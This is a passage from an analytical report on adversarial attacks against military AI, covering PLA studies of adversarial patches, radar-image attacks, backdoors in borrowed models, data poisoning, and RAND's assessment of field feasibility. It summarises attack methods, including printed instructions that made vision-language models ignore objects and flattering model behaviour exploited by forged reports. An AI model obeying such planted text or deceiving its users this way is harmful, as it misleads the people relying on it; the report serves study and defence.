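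Time is also an incomplete measure of the damage, because a model can give a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. If it confidently mistakes an inflatable decoy for a missile launcher, the kill chain runs at full speed and wastes a missile, but Chen's sum shows no harm.

### An airfield raid in a wargame

Chen tested the argument in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. The blue side attacks an airfield with F-35 fighters, supported by reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone and an E-3 early-warning aircraft. The red side defends it with ground-based air defences and F-22 fighters.

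In the first run, the airfield carries no adversarial pattern. The drone locates the target almost at once, and the F-35s take off and destroy it. In the second run, red has used textures and spotlights to put adversarial patterns on the target. The drone scans the buildings from a distance, but its AI module doesn't recognise any of them as the target, and it moves on. Blue's commander knows from other intelligence that a target is there and sends the drone back for a closer look. It recognises the target from about three nautical miles away, close enough for red's air defences to shoot it down quickly. Red now knows what blue is planning, and blue's commander calls off the attack.

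| | Without patterns | With patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition coefficient | 1 | random, 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Total mission time | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Result | target destroyed | attack abandoned |

The top row of the table, which explains the other rows, is a coefficient for how well the drone could recognise the target. Chen set it to 1 for the first run and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. The experiment used no image, recognition software or pattern, and nobody attacked a model. The results therefore show what might follow if an attack works, but are not evidence that one would.

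Nothing in the second run is specific to AI, either. A lower coefficient could just as well stand for smoke, fog or camouflage netting, which also make a target harder to recognise. The range is also very wide, since 0.9 presumably means that the drone recognises the target nearly as well as before, and 0.1 that it hardly does. A different draw might have let the F-35s through, but Chen gives one result for each condition and doesn't report which value the software drew or how many times the scenario ran.

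Most of the damage came from the decision to fly closer. The commander could have asked a person to look at the drone's pictures, since a pattern that fools a classifier may not hide a hangar from a human. The commander might not have needed the drone, because the blue side had satellites and already knew a target was there, and an airfield stays in the same place for decades. A mobile missile launcher would have been a fairer test, because its position goes out of date within minutes.

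The scenario's idea that an adversarial pattern can be useful without working at every distance is still worth taking seriously. If the pattern only forces a drone to come much closer before recognising anything, it may bring an expensive aircraft within range of ordinary missiles. Its usefulness therefore depends on the distance at which recognition returns. Chen's figure of three nautical miles came from the wargame's settings, but an experimenter could measure the distance with a real model and a real pattern.

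Chen never names the enemy. Blue's aircraft are all American types, but so are red's F-22s, so the scenario doesn't represent any particular war. PLA exercises normally cast the home side as red, which fits Chen's scenario, where red uses the patterns and wins. In the conclusion, Chen predicts that military AI research will focus on protecting one's own systems and on using adversarial examples to "reduce the reliability of the enemy's AI". Chen also expects the danger to slow the adoption of military AI until the software is more stable.

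### Stated aims and imagined enemies

Three other studies do involve real models. Two report experiments and one reviews the experiments of others, and their authors state quite different purposes.

*Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*, has the clearest military purpose. The researchers work at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which designs space rockets and ballistic missiles. They call research on deceiving "intelligent reconnaissance" urgent and give their aim as "the protection of high-value targets". The model they want to deceive would belong to whoever is looking for those targets, but they name no country. The earlier work they cite on hiding military aircraft and ships concerns reconnaissance by drone. Four of the five researchers list AI security and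 countermeasures among their research interests, so the study was probably not a one-off.

Yang and colleagues also give military names to standard technical ideas. They call an untargeted attack deception (欺骗) and a targeted one camouflage (伪装). They chose "civilian car" as the wrong label for everything from howitzers to amphibious assault ships.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Adv-Camou, a method that covers a vehicle's body with a pattern designed to fool a classifier from every side. Most of the researchers work at the PLA's Army Engineering University or Army Military Transportation University, but they state no military aim and describe no enemy. They justify the work by the safety of self-driving cars and hope it will help to secure recognition systems and develop "privacy protection technology". The only outside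 system they attacked belongs to Clarifai, an American company that sells image recognition.

The affiliations suggest a possible military use but don't prove one. Staff at military universities need to publish, as other academics do, and the National Natural Science Foundation, a civilian body, funded the work. The results could help an engineer hide army trucks from drones or test how easily a painted car confuses a self-driving taxi.

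*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has a stated purpose somewhere between these two. The researchers, from the National University of Defense Technology, reviewed published attacks on software that recognises targets in radar images, along with defences. In their view, anyone who deploys such software will have to consider "how to design and defend against" adversarial examples. The word "countermeasures" in the English title translates the ambiguous 对抗, which could just as reasonably be translated as "adversarial" in this review.

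Gao and colleagues discuss what they call non-cooperative recognition, in which the side using the radar and the side being observed know little about each other and can't exchange information. They don't name an enemy, but this is the normal situation between two armed forces, and the review considers it from both sides. Its opening example is a self-propelled howitzer that a network mistakes for a bulldozer.

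### Results on photographs and painted cars

Yang and colleagues trained two widely used image networks, VggNet and ResNet, and combined them into a single classifier. The training pictures showed 20 kinds of target, including main battle tanks, helicopters and early-warning aircraft, and came from a national contest that the National University of Defense Technology helps to run. The researchers added photographs of civilian cars from a public American collection. The classifier correctly labelled 95.7% of the 1,200 test pictures before the attack and 6.0% with the best adversarial patch.

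Getting the model to label military targets as civilian cars was harder. The text gives the success rate as 38.2%, but the paper's formula and table give 42.5%, which is probably the right figure. The rate for a rival method from the civilian literature was 11.6%.

Both of the best results needed a circular patch covering up to 60% of the picture, which on a real tank would probably extend onto the ground around it. With a patch covering 10% of the picture and the pattern at its strongest setting, accuracy fell to 42.7%, but only 0.2% of the targets passed as cars. When Yang and colleagues split the large circle into four smaller ones, the share passing as cars fell from 42.5% to 24.3%. A patch that a vehicle could carry might therefore stop the classifier from recognising a tank without making it label the tank as a car.

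The attackers also knew part of the classifier, because it contained the VggNet they had used to design the patch. When they designed the patch with ResNet instead, accuracy fell only to 27.3%. Even the smallest and faintest VggNet patch cut accuracy to 48.1%, while a ResNet patch of the same size and strength left it at 93.4%. Much of the main result may therefore come from one network that was unusually easy to fool.

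Yang and colleagues tried a different task, finding ships in satellite pictures, with patches covering less than 2% of the box around each ship. The patches roughly halved the share of ships that the detector found, from 33.7% to 16.2%, and the share of its detections that were correct, from 52.2% to 26.9%. Even without the patches, the detector missed two-thirds of the ships.

All of these were digital attacks. Duan and colleagues went further by applying their pattern to a jeep in a simulated city. They designed the pattern against four networks at once, hoping it would also fool networks they had not used. They photographed the jeep from 120 angles in bright light and 120 in dim light. The pattern had to make the networks classify the jeep as either a tractor or a traffic light.

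Three networks that had played no part in the design classified the patterned jeep as a tractor in 15.8% to 86.7% of the pictures, and as a traffic light in 5.8% to 58.3%, depending on the network and the lighting. For comparison, covering the jeep with ordinary pictures of tractors worked at most 5.8% of the time. The designed pattern can therefore fool models that weren't used to design it, but its success rate on one network doesn't predict its rate on another. Duan and colleagues think tractors were the easier choice because jeeps have similar wheels.

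The paper's two headline numbers come from separate tests:

- **A commercial system.** The authors gave Clarifai's general-purpose classifier 100 pictures of the patterned vehicle. It confidently labelled 42 of them as a tractor, although the authors had no knowledge of its design.
- **A physical object.** They 3D-printed a patterned model vehicle, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. Across five videos and 2,126 frames, a network called Inception-v3 saw a tractor about 66% of the time. In the separate videos the rate ranged from 58% to 72%.

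The test with a physical object was a white-box attack, because Inception-v3 was one of the four networks used to design the pattern. The Clarifai test was a black-box attack, but it seems to have used computer-generated pictures. The authors report no test of a physical object against an unfamiliar model, which is what an army would need. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't give the result of such a test, because the two tests used different classifiers and the effects of printing and of switching models may not be independent.

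### Radar

Radar matters more than photography for many weapons because it works at night and through cloud. Gao and colleagues list 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images. Nine consider only attackers with full knowledge of the target model, and only two try to make the model give a particular wrong label. Thirteen use MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of military vehicle images. Networks already identify its vehicles with over 99% accuracy, so the field has mostly studied how to break models on a fairly easy test.

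In one study in the review, attackers fooled classifiers more than 60% of the time without access to the model or its training data. But Gao and colleagues warn that such attacks usually succeed less often and take so long to compute that they are hard to use in real time.

The review also covers four studies of range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects a radar pulse along the line of sight. In one, small changes across the whole profile caused a network to misclassify an An-26 transport as a Yak-42 airliner. In another, the researchers altered only a few points, choosing changes that a jammer might be able to produce, and the network classified an An-26 as a small Cessna. This second study comes closest in the review to a weapon concept, because many military aircraft already carry jammers. However, the researchers didn't account for the aircraft turning,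 which changes the profile.

Radar attackers face a problem that people painting patterns don't, because a change to a radar image stays in the file until something physical alters the echo in the same way. Researchers have begun to limit their changes to ones that real reflecting shapes could cause, but so far only for single images of stationary targets. In mid-2023, Gao and colleagues concluded that the work was still mainly theoretical and a long way from practical use. Their judgment carries some weight because they work in the field and would benefit from making it sound more advanced, but it doesn't cover classified projects or later ones. How far any of these laboratory results would carry over to operations is a separate dispute.

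Gao and colleagues also point out a weakness caused by secrecy. A force rarely has many radar images of an opponent's newest equipment, so its engineers often adapt a network that someone else has trained on other pictures, using the few images they have. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in the original network could control what the adapted one recognises. They present this as an opportunity for the attacker, who would need a trigger too subtle to notice, and as a reason for the defender to inspect borrowed models. When they wrote, they knew of no published study of a backdoor in radar recognition.

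## The Chinese case for caution

Any armed force that uses neural networks built by others, including the PLA, is exposed to backdoors hidden in them. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a military intelligence model that researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities built on Llama, a language model from the American company Meta. Many Chinese defence writers treat such weaknesses as a reason for the PLA to go slowly with its own AI, test it hard and keep officers in command of it.

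### Journal articles, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick's review offers the most systematic evidence for these years. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI in full and selected 59 that discuss obstacles, 20 of them by people in the PLA or its academies. Because of this selection, the review is good evidence of what concerns these authors, but not of how common such concerns are in the PLA. The search behind the 130 also paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which favours authors who already think about escalation.

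Several Chinese writers describe as dangers the same attacks that others recommend. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in 2021 that an adversary could contaminate the data an AI system learns from until the system makes errors or becomes unusable. Zeng Zilin wrote that networks with too little training data cope badly with new situations and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun cited a 2011 cyberattack on drones at an American air base in Nevada to show that even the most advanced armed forces can't keep every intruder out, and they feared intruders who tamper with algorithms. Zhang Xiaojun worried that defenders may not know whether an enemy is already inside their networks, an uncertainty that a good backdoor also creates.

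The PLA also lacks combat data, because China hasn't fought a war for more than four decades. Li Bo-xia and colleagues argue that exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of combat. They expect even real fighting to produce unreliable data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. For example, if an inflatable missile launcher fools a PLA model and the staff adds the picture to the training set as a real launcher, the next version of the model will be slightly worse.

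Some proposed remedies for data scarcity make contamination easier because they could let outsiders influence what the PLA's models learn. Zeng is among those who favour transfer learning, which adapts borrowed models to new tasks. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da complain that some military data is still on paper and seldom reaches a computer, and they suggest working with commercial data firms.

Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the tests themselves can be dangerous. Xue Ying and Fang Chao write that engineers struggle to measure how intelligent a system is, and that people won't trust what they can't verify. Other authors want common standards, test datasets for AI-guided missiles, and a rule that suppliers test their own parts before the system is assembled. Testing each part would catch faulty ones, but an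 attacker may be able to exploit how sound parts work together, so the writers Bresnick cites also want tests of whole systems.

Bresnick finds that these authors generally favour building military AI, and cites only one, Ma Zhixuan, as explicitly calling for caution in applying it. Most of them also think the United States is ahead, which could as easily be a reason for hurrying as for caution.

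### Warnings since 2023

The warnings have continued as the PLA has adopted more AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily printed in 2023, 132 of which dealt with military AI. Some of the writers feared that an enemy would contaminate the PLA's data, or that camouflage and deception would leave the PLA with a mix of true and false reports that it couldn't check.

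Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, concludes that the PLA understands the dangers and is betting on AI anyway, because its theorists expect entirely new forms of war. One of them cited the example of early twentieth-century London, where the manure of 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. He thought many problems of conventional war might disappear in the same way. Deception seems unlikely to disappear, since an enemy will adapt it to whatever kind of war comes next.

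The broadest recent review is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They drew on more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, though they could get only the abstracts of some journal articles. They found many of the same worries as Bresnick, along with more engineering work. Some researchers were trying to compensate for the lack of underwater and air-combat data. In a paper on defences against backdoors, a team at the PLA's Army Research Institute had developed a way to assess how vulnerable AI systems are. Two analysts, Zeng and Li, warned that an enemy could deceive the PLA's AI with fake signals, maps and videos, and expected AI to change the fog of war but not remove it.

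Wang and colleagues also report a concern that AI makes mistakes no person would make, and that users may overlook these mistakes because they are hard to imagine. This matters for human supervision because an officer who checks a model's work for human errors may miss one caused by an adversarial pattern.

The two reviews differ on strategic stability. Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed feared for it, while Wang and colleagues found little about escalation. The difference probably comes from the reviews' sources, not from the PLA having stopped worrying. Bresnick searched for articles on strategic stability, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals.

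Concern about data has grown quickly in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number linking AI to data quality or management rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share concerned with data more than tripled, from 0.9% to 3.1%. Keyword counts measure how often a subject comes up, but they are weak evidence of what the articles argue.

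In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most senior generals, the latest in a long purge. Officers who fear being purged have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and their reports may later feed the software that advises commanders. PLA Daily publishes articles about fabricated data and bad training data, but Lim looked for any that connected the purges to the PLA's data or its AI and found none. The editors may see the connection but be unable to print it.

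False reports of this kind would corrupt a model much as an enemy's data poisoning would, and they might be harder to catch because they come from authorized officers through the proper channels. Lim thinks models that learn mainly from sensor data, such as targeting models, are much less exposed to false reports.

### Officers who overrule the machine

The usual Chinese answer to unreliable AI is to leave the decision to a person. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* describes a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 that favours having humans plan and AI execute. Software may analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders make the final decision, partly because a machine can't take responsibility for it. The article is probably by Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College and Qin Fangfei, who published on AI and command in the same newspaper that day.

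Lieutenant General He Lei took a similar position in 2024, calling for tight limits on AI in wartime and insisting that humans keep authority over life and death, according to Defense One. *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) reports that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the principle of human authority over nuclear weapons by the end of that year. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) explained the uses and limits of military AI to ordinary sailors in the navy's newspaper.

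Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 that explicitly gave the commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from growth in the number of articles about AI, since the share making this point rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Still, eight years of repetition in the PLA's official newspaper is much better evidence of an institutional position than any single essay.

Having the authority to approve a strike doesn't protect commanders from deception if they rely on a model that has mislabelled the target as a missile launcher. PLA Daily addressed part of this problem in April 2025, warning that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. According to Defense One, the proposed remedy is to add deception to simulations and run war games with humans and machines, so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice.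 Later commentary proposed that instructors examine when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

The proposal is sensible, but how well it works depends on how often the advice is bad. Suppose trained officers overrule 60% of bad recommendations and 10% of good ones, and that overruling bad advice always leads to a good decision.

| Bad recommendations out of 100 | Good decisions if officers always obey | Good decisions if they overrule |
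|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 87 |
| 40 | 60 | 78 |

With these error rates, overruling the machine helps only when more than one in seven of its recommendations is bad. A drill with many decoys could therefore make officers too suspicious for a war in which the enemy deceives them less often. Asking officers to explain their decisions is the more valuable part of the remedy, because it might teach them to tell good advice from bad instead of just trusting the machine less.

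The remedy also depends on officers whose weaknesses may be one reason China's leaders want AI. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for things its officers often struggle to do. These include judging a situation independently and making their own operational decisions, according to Wang and colleagues. An officer who can't do either will be bad at overruling software. Lim cites an argument by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for officers they don't fully trust.

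### False material in intelligence work

Generative AI, which produces text and images, raises the same problem for intelligence analysts, who read what the enemy publishes. In November 2023, Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science warned that foreign competitors could use it to forge technical documents and create deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) to mislead Chinese research on foreign weapons. Haver also cites a 2024 paper by Sun Yazhou and colleagues at the same academy, who thought the limits of ChatGPT-like software in command systems could have catastrophic consequences for intelligence. That year, Yuan Weilin and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that deepfakes make it harder to use the internet as a source.

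An analyst may notice something wrong with a forged report when reading it, but may never see the report if a model summarizes it. Tang and colleagues therefore want software that traces each statement back to its source, and repeated checks by people. They advise introducing generative AI gradually and evaluating how well it works.

Despite the advice to go gradually, buyers seem to have moved quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Haver found the first military and defence-industry procurement documents mentioning DeepSeek in February. By late May there were more than 150 mentions, some of them repeated references to the same documents. The records don't show whether the PLA was using the models for intelligence, though a contractor claims to have supplied it with a DeepSeek-based model for that purpose. Rapid buying doesn't prove careless use,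 since some of it may be for trials.

PLA Daily was still raising the concern in June 2026, when it called AI sycophancy, the flattering of users, a "severe threat". According to Liu, the newspaper was worried about its effects on intelligence assessment, command and wargaming. Sycophancy can occur without enemy interference, but an enemy could exploit it. If a PLA commander already believes that a landing will come in the north, a few forged reports pointing north might be enough to confirm that belief, because the model will tend to favour them.

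### Attack first or protect first

The same article can be read as evidence of offensive plans or of caution. Defense One presents a May 2025 PLA Daily article, which describes a scheme for targeting data, algorithms and computing power, as a plan for attacking enemy AI. Wang and colleagues cite an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, very probably the same one, for the worry that adversaries might attack computing centres or power plants on which the PLA's AI depends. The coatings and emitters that Defense One describes favour the offensive reading, because an army puts them on its own vehicles to fool an enemy. The passage on striking power plants is more ambiguous, since it could express a threat to adversaries, a fear of attack by them, or both.

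Other warnings can just as easily be read as ideas for attacking an enemy's AI. Zeng and Ma both wrote about the American military's use of AI, so the PLA can learn from their lists of weaknesses both what to avoid and what to attack. The forged technical documents that Tang and colleagues fear could also be used against an enemy's language models, a subject on which PLA writers have published little openly offensive work. Haver points out that Chinese counterintelligence could use the same method against Western analysts.

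Some authors don't apply their warnings to their own side. In 2024 Shi Haiming and two co-authors argued that "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States, would intervene abroad more readily once it had large numbers of autonomous weapons. In the same article they expected groups of unmanned systems to become the main actors in war, but they didn't warn that China would also intervene more readily, at least in the passages that Wang and colleagues quote.

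A warning about a method is good evidence that the writer understands it, but only weak evidence that the writer's country plans to use it. The Pentagon's research on making models robust, for example, does not prove that the United States intends to poison Chinese models. Explicit recommendations to both attack and defend are stronger evidence. In 2021, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli told commanders to screen out bad data and to become skilled at producing it.

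A writer can consistently want both attack and defense, so the practical disagreement is over which should come first when specialists are limited. Some work serves both purposes. By finding a pattern that fools a common type of network, a team learns something about the enemy's models and its own. But digitizing gunnery records, checking suppliers and drilling officers to overrule software mainly protect the PLA, while building decoys and studying American models mainly help it attack.

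Prioritizing attack makes the most sense for an army that uses little AI and faces an enemy that depends on it. Most of the writers Bresnick studied thought the PLA was behind, and those who favored attack could have cited that assessment in support. The argument weakens with every model the PLA puts into service, because an enemy can attack those models too.

The published research doesn't show either side winning this argument. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of the PLA's AI research went into better weapons and faster kill chains, which adds to the systems that the cautious writers want to protect.

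## Whether the attacks would work in the field

Chinese writers who want to attack enemy AI and those who worry about the PLA's own AI both assume that an opponent could exploit a model's faults in wartime. The most detailed challenge to that assumption is an American study, RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are less dangerous to the American armed forces than academic papers imply, because they require too much knowledge, are hard to deliver and often have cheaper alternatives.

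In the study's scenario, American forces look for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI analyses each feed, other software combines the detections, and people check what it reports. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset. The study doesn't cover decoys, which cause false alarms, or attackers who break into the network first. Its conclusion therefore leaves out much of the Chinese scheme for attacking data, in which false targets are prominent.

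### What RAND tested

The first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it by altering every pixel in the pictures, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
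|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even the attacker with the least knowledge made the model nearly useless. This result is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that attackers need too much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that any substitute model would closely resemble the target, which is less likely with military data.

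For the second experiment, they put printed patches on a Jeep and along its route at a desert site, then filmed it with a drone from as high as 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors. Patches inserted digitally cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches caused errors only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), where a detector might report the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern, but the detectors could still find the Jeep.

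Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch the size of a football field. That probably overstates the difficulty, because the difficulty depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers in the image, and an aircraft with a longer lens would see both the vehicle and its patch in more detail.

They also calculate that a patch that works in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, since a camera records 30 frames a second. This assumes the failures are independent, but successive frames of one vehicle from one angle look nearly the same, so the failures would probably come in bursts with long gaps between them.

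A simulation added foot-wide corner reflectors, which return a strong echo, to vehicles in radar images. The detector's score on a standard measure of locating and identifying objects, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. Scattering the reflectors at random didn't change the score. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56.

The voice test is the best evidence for using simpler methods. Software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A crafted adversarial attack reduced that to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener wouldn't notice, seriously reduced accuracy. The comparison puts the crafted attack at some disadvantage, because its designers built it to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues thought adversarial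 attacks were closest to being useful in audio, and cited a newer method that had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials.

They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had reported only their best examples.

### Four conditions for a painted pattern

To hide a vehicle from an enemy's AI, an attacker needs a good enough copy of the enemy's model. The attacker also needs a pattern that still works through a real camera, against the enemy's other sensors, and after the enemy retrains its model.

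Of the conditions for a successful attack, recent research has most relaxed the need to know the enemy's model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that were designed against two detectors but also substantially degraded others not used in the design. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker who sees only the model's final answers does nearly as well as one with partial access to its workings, though most armies would not have access even to the answers.

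Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, needed neither access to the target model nor answers from it. They put written instructions on physical objects, and the models followed the text as if it came from their users. Against ten models, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time, and it still worked when they varied distance, viewpoint and lighting. A tarpaulin printed with an instruction to ignore the truck underneath would be very cheap. But it would work only if the enemy used this kind of model on its imagery, and any analyst who looked at the picture could also read the instruction.

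*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, using about 300 pictures of each. The attacker knew the target model, a modern image classifier, and tried to make it output one particular wrong label. The patches succeeded in 45% of the pictures, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | Beyond 45° |
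|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

Researchers usually estimate such results by warping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into a picture. At close range and steep angles, this method predicted 60% success, but the real patches succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so many published rates may be too high. The 66.9% in the middle row also shows that a patch's success rate doesn't fall steadily as the view gets worse. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also reports erratic results, with unexplained spikes at some distances. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches worked best from 1 to 1.5 metres, which is useful against a doorway camera but not against a drone.

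Attacks have worked better against aerial detection than these results would suggest. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests on cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres up. Roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal in a street, and to between 21% and 75% in a car park. Strips laid around the car had lowered confidence more than roof patches did in digital tests, but they did worse outdoors, probably because of small errors in placement.

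Lower confidence hides a car only if it falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If a detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 34% of normal (0.31) hides the car, but a fall to 75% (0.67) doesn't. The attacker also knew the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements are probably from 2022 or earlier.

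Their digital tests also support RAND's argument about cheaper means. On the scale used in the radar test, the detector scored 56 on unmarked cars, 20 on cars with a random pattern on the roof, and 6 on cars with a designed roof patch. Covering the roof with almost anything would therefore produce more than two-thirds of the drop. Simulated rain, snow and fog cut the score for unmarked cars to 34, so bad weather weakens the detector as well as the patch.

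An attack designed for one type of sensor may not work on another. A printed pattern doesn't affect radar, for example, and a reflector doesn't affect radio interception. Attacks exist for other single sensors, including infrared cameras. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an infrared patch that made widely used image models label people as zebras, giraffes and frisbees. Fooling a normal camera, an infrared camera and a radar together is much harder, though Chinese firms already sell camouflage that works against all three without targeting AI.

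How much the extra sensors help depends on how the defender combines their outputs. Suppose an attack fools each of three sensors 70% of the time, independently. If one detection is enough to raise the alarm, the target escapes only when all three sensors fail, which happens 34% of the time (0.7³). If the software takes a majority vote, the target escapes when at least two fail, which happens 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single sensor. The one-detection rule is safer against hidden targets but raises more false alarms, which helps an enemy with plenty of decoys.

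Zhang and colleagues also warn against majority voting, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Although nobody was attacking the car, two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in under six seconds and discarded her previous track each time.

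**Retraining.** RAND's radar test shows how completely a defender can recover after identifying an attack. Zhang and colleagues expect developing a fix to take days to weeks and installing it only hours, so a discovered attack might work just once. Discovering an attack is harder, because a successful attack of this kind triggers no alarm to investigate. Routine retraining may not help much. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch designed on OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera pictures and instructions into robot movements, almost completely disabled a version of the same model that had been trained further.

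### Multiplying the conditions

If an attacker has a 0.7 chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and the conditions are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The 0.7 figure is illustrative, and it is probably too high for an army that has never captured the system it wants to fool.

The four conditions are probably not independent either. An attacker who captures an enemy drone gets its model and its camera, and can keep testing patterns outdoors until one works, so meeting the first condition would make the second much easier to meet. But meeting one condition can also make another harder. A pattern large and bold enough to work at a distance is also easy for an analyst to notice, photograph and add to the next training set. If each condition has a 0.7 chance of being met, the combined chance could be anywhere from 0, if the conditions conflict enough,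 to 0.7, if they are always met together.

Shared base models are one reason to expect a figure above 0.24. The patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* also transferred to four other versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on different tasks. An armed force that adapts a public model gives its enemies a close substitute for its own. This exposes the PLA at least as much as the United States, since Chinese military researchers have built on Meta's Llama. A model that a contractor trained privately on classified images would give an attacker less to start from.

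The multiplication also treats an attack as either working or failing, while Chen's simulation depends on delay. If patterns make the software unsure about 200 vehicles a day and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one, the enemy's analysts spend ten hours a day checking, even if they eventually identify every vehicle.

Patches are harder to use for delay than this suggests, because they tend to work only at close range. In the Jeep test, an approaching drone would have detected the vehicle first and lost it only within the last 30 metres or so. Patches may therefore be more useful for disrupting the final seconds of a drone's attack than for avoiding the search before it, though none of these studies tested that.

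Advocates of attack can also answer that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender must cover them all. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this with the example of the Second World War, when radar and radio jamming kept overtaking each other. Both sides' equipment failed often, and the side that noticed and replaced it faster had the advantage. This history seems a better guide than the idea of a single decisive flaw, and it implies that an attacker would need a steady supply of new methods.

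### Poisoning and the data supply

Data poisoning faces different obstacles. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists several ways to do it. An enemy can stage scenes for sensors whose recordings will later become training data, break into the database, or alter the model directly. Only staging scenes requires no break-in, and it works only if the defender's analysts also misjudge the recordings.

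An attacker may not need many poisoned examples. In *AI Warfare*, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as finding that 100 to 500 can compromise a large model. In a collection of ten million documents, 500 would be one in 20,000, too few for spot checks to find reliably. But this second-hand summary leaves out what the compromised models did, which matters because making a model produce nonsense after a certain phrase is much less useful to an enemy than making it miss a particular kind of ship.

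The finding matters most for models that learn from public text, because anyone can publish 500 web pages. Inserting 500 images into a classified radar dataset would take a spy, a corrupt supplier or a successful hack, unless the system was built on a public model that was already poisoned.

Retraining can remove a model's weakness to a known pattern, but a fault caused by poisoning comes back if the defender retrains on the same contaminated data. A painted backdoor trigger, like any other pattern, still has to work at different distances and camera angles. The research shows that poisoning can be done with few examples, but provides little evidence on whether an enemy could get them into a weapon's training data.

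### Defences and the American programmes

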